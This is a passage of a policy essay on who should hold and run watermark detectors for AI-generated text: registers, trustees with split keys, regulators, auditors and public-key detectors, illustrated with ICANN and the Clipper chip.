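A register would be easier to run than the detectors because it needs no keys, and it would spare people from searching for a hundred separate tools. To run the detectors, the body would need the companies' secrets, and a break-in could expose all of them. Srinivasan suggested charging for each query, which would slow attackers, and giving developers of open models part of the fee to encourage them to register. That plan now fits poorly with the EU Code, which makes detection free for most users, so the companies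 would probably have to pay dues. If dues were proportional to revenue, the largest companies might expect the most influence, so the body would need a board on which they couldn't outvote everyone else.

Nemecek and colleagues ask for less centralisation, with a common way to submit a text to each provider's detector and get an answer with a stated error rate. Each company would keep its own key. That seems a better first step than a shared store of secrets, although checking a confidential text might still mean sending it to several companies.

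**A regulator or independent trustee.** A trustee could run the detector when a provider refuses to, or repeat a disputed test. To make theft harder, several trustees can each hold a share of the key. In a small example modulo 23, the key is 7. The provider picks a random number, 5, and gives trustee x the value 7 + 5x:

- Trustee 1 gets 12.
- Trustee 2 gets 17.
- Trustee 3 gets 22.

Any two trustees can work out the key. For example, trustees 1 and 2 see that their values differ by 5, and subtract 5 from trustee 1's value of 12 to get 7. One trustee alone learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits a share of 12 with some choice of random number. ICANN similarly protects the master key for domain name security. At least three of seven outside representatives must normally take part before its staff can use the key at either of two sites.

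With a protocol like VOW, the trustees could answer a query without assembling the watermark key. With today's watermarks, they would normally have to assemble it, preferably inside sealed hardware. The provider would still have the whole key in either case, so trustees would add a second way to check but would not prevent a leak at the company.

A regulator can also have influence without holding the watermark key. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* divides the work among a regulator that sets the rules, a certified auditor that does the tests, and a provider that keeps its key and method secret. The provider has to let the auditor generate text from the same model with the watermark on and off. The auditor's keyless detector may be unreliable on single texts, but the paired outputs would also let the auditor test the provider's own detector. No organisation yet accredits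 such auditors, according to Nemecek and colleagues, so somebody would first have to decide what they should test.

A government that held the watermark key could forge watermarks as well as read them. If a whistle-blower leaked a genuine memo, officials could circulate a reworded, watermarked version and announce that a chatbot had invented the memo. They could also learn which journalists were checking which documents. Aremu and colleagues warn that if accounts have separate keys, an authority could keep tracking the same people after an investigation ends.

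No source reports a government doing this with a watermark detector, but governments do publish altered pictures. Fortune (2026) describes the White House's picture of Levy Armstrong as one of many AI-edited images from the administration. When asked about it, a spokesperson replied, "The memes will continue." A government that published such a picture and also ran the detector would be judging its own work. People could discover the change to the Levy Armstrong picture without a detector because another official had already posted the original.

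The Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993, is a warning about letting governments hold keys in trust. The chip would have encrypted phone calls, while two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key for use in authorised wiretaps. A researcher found a way round this arrangement in 1994, and the plan soon collapsed, partly because few people wanted to buy a phone the government could listen to. A watermark key is less dangerous because it doesn't reveal private messages. But if the EU required companies to hand over their keys, less democratic governments could demand the same as a condition of doing business.

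A regulator should set standards, order tests and punish false answers, but not hold working keys permanently. When a court needs an independent test, it can appoint an expert for that one case. If a company closes, the regulator may have to take the old detector, as the EU Code provides, but holding it is less risky once the company no longer marks new text with that key.

Google's portal shows that a company can open an upload service to the public without publishing its secrets. This gives most people access and lets outsiders find mistakes, as Schenk did with Gemini. But users still have to trust Google, which sees the file and calculates the answer. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* cites the "detection dilemma", the idea that a detector becomes less effective as more people can use it and learn how to avoid it. For text, experiments by Milis and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no answers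 with a daily limit keep this problem manageable.

A detector that works with a public key would let people check content without the provider, and a person accused of using AI could repeat the accuser's test. But no regulator could stop people from using it for mass screening, and the present versions miss most short or edited texts. For now, they can't replace detectors that one party runs on behalf of others.
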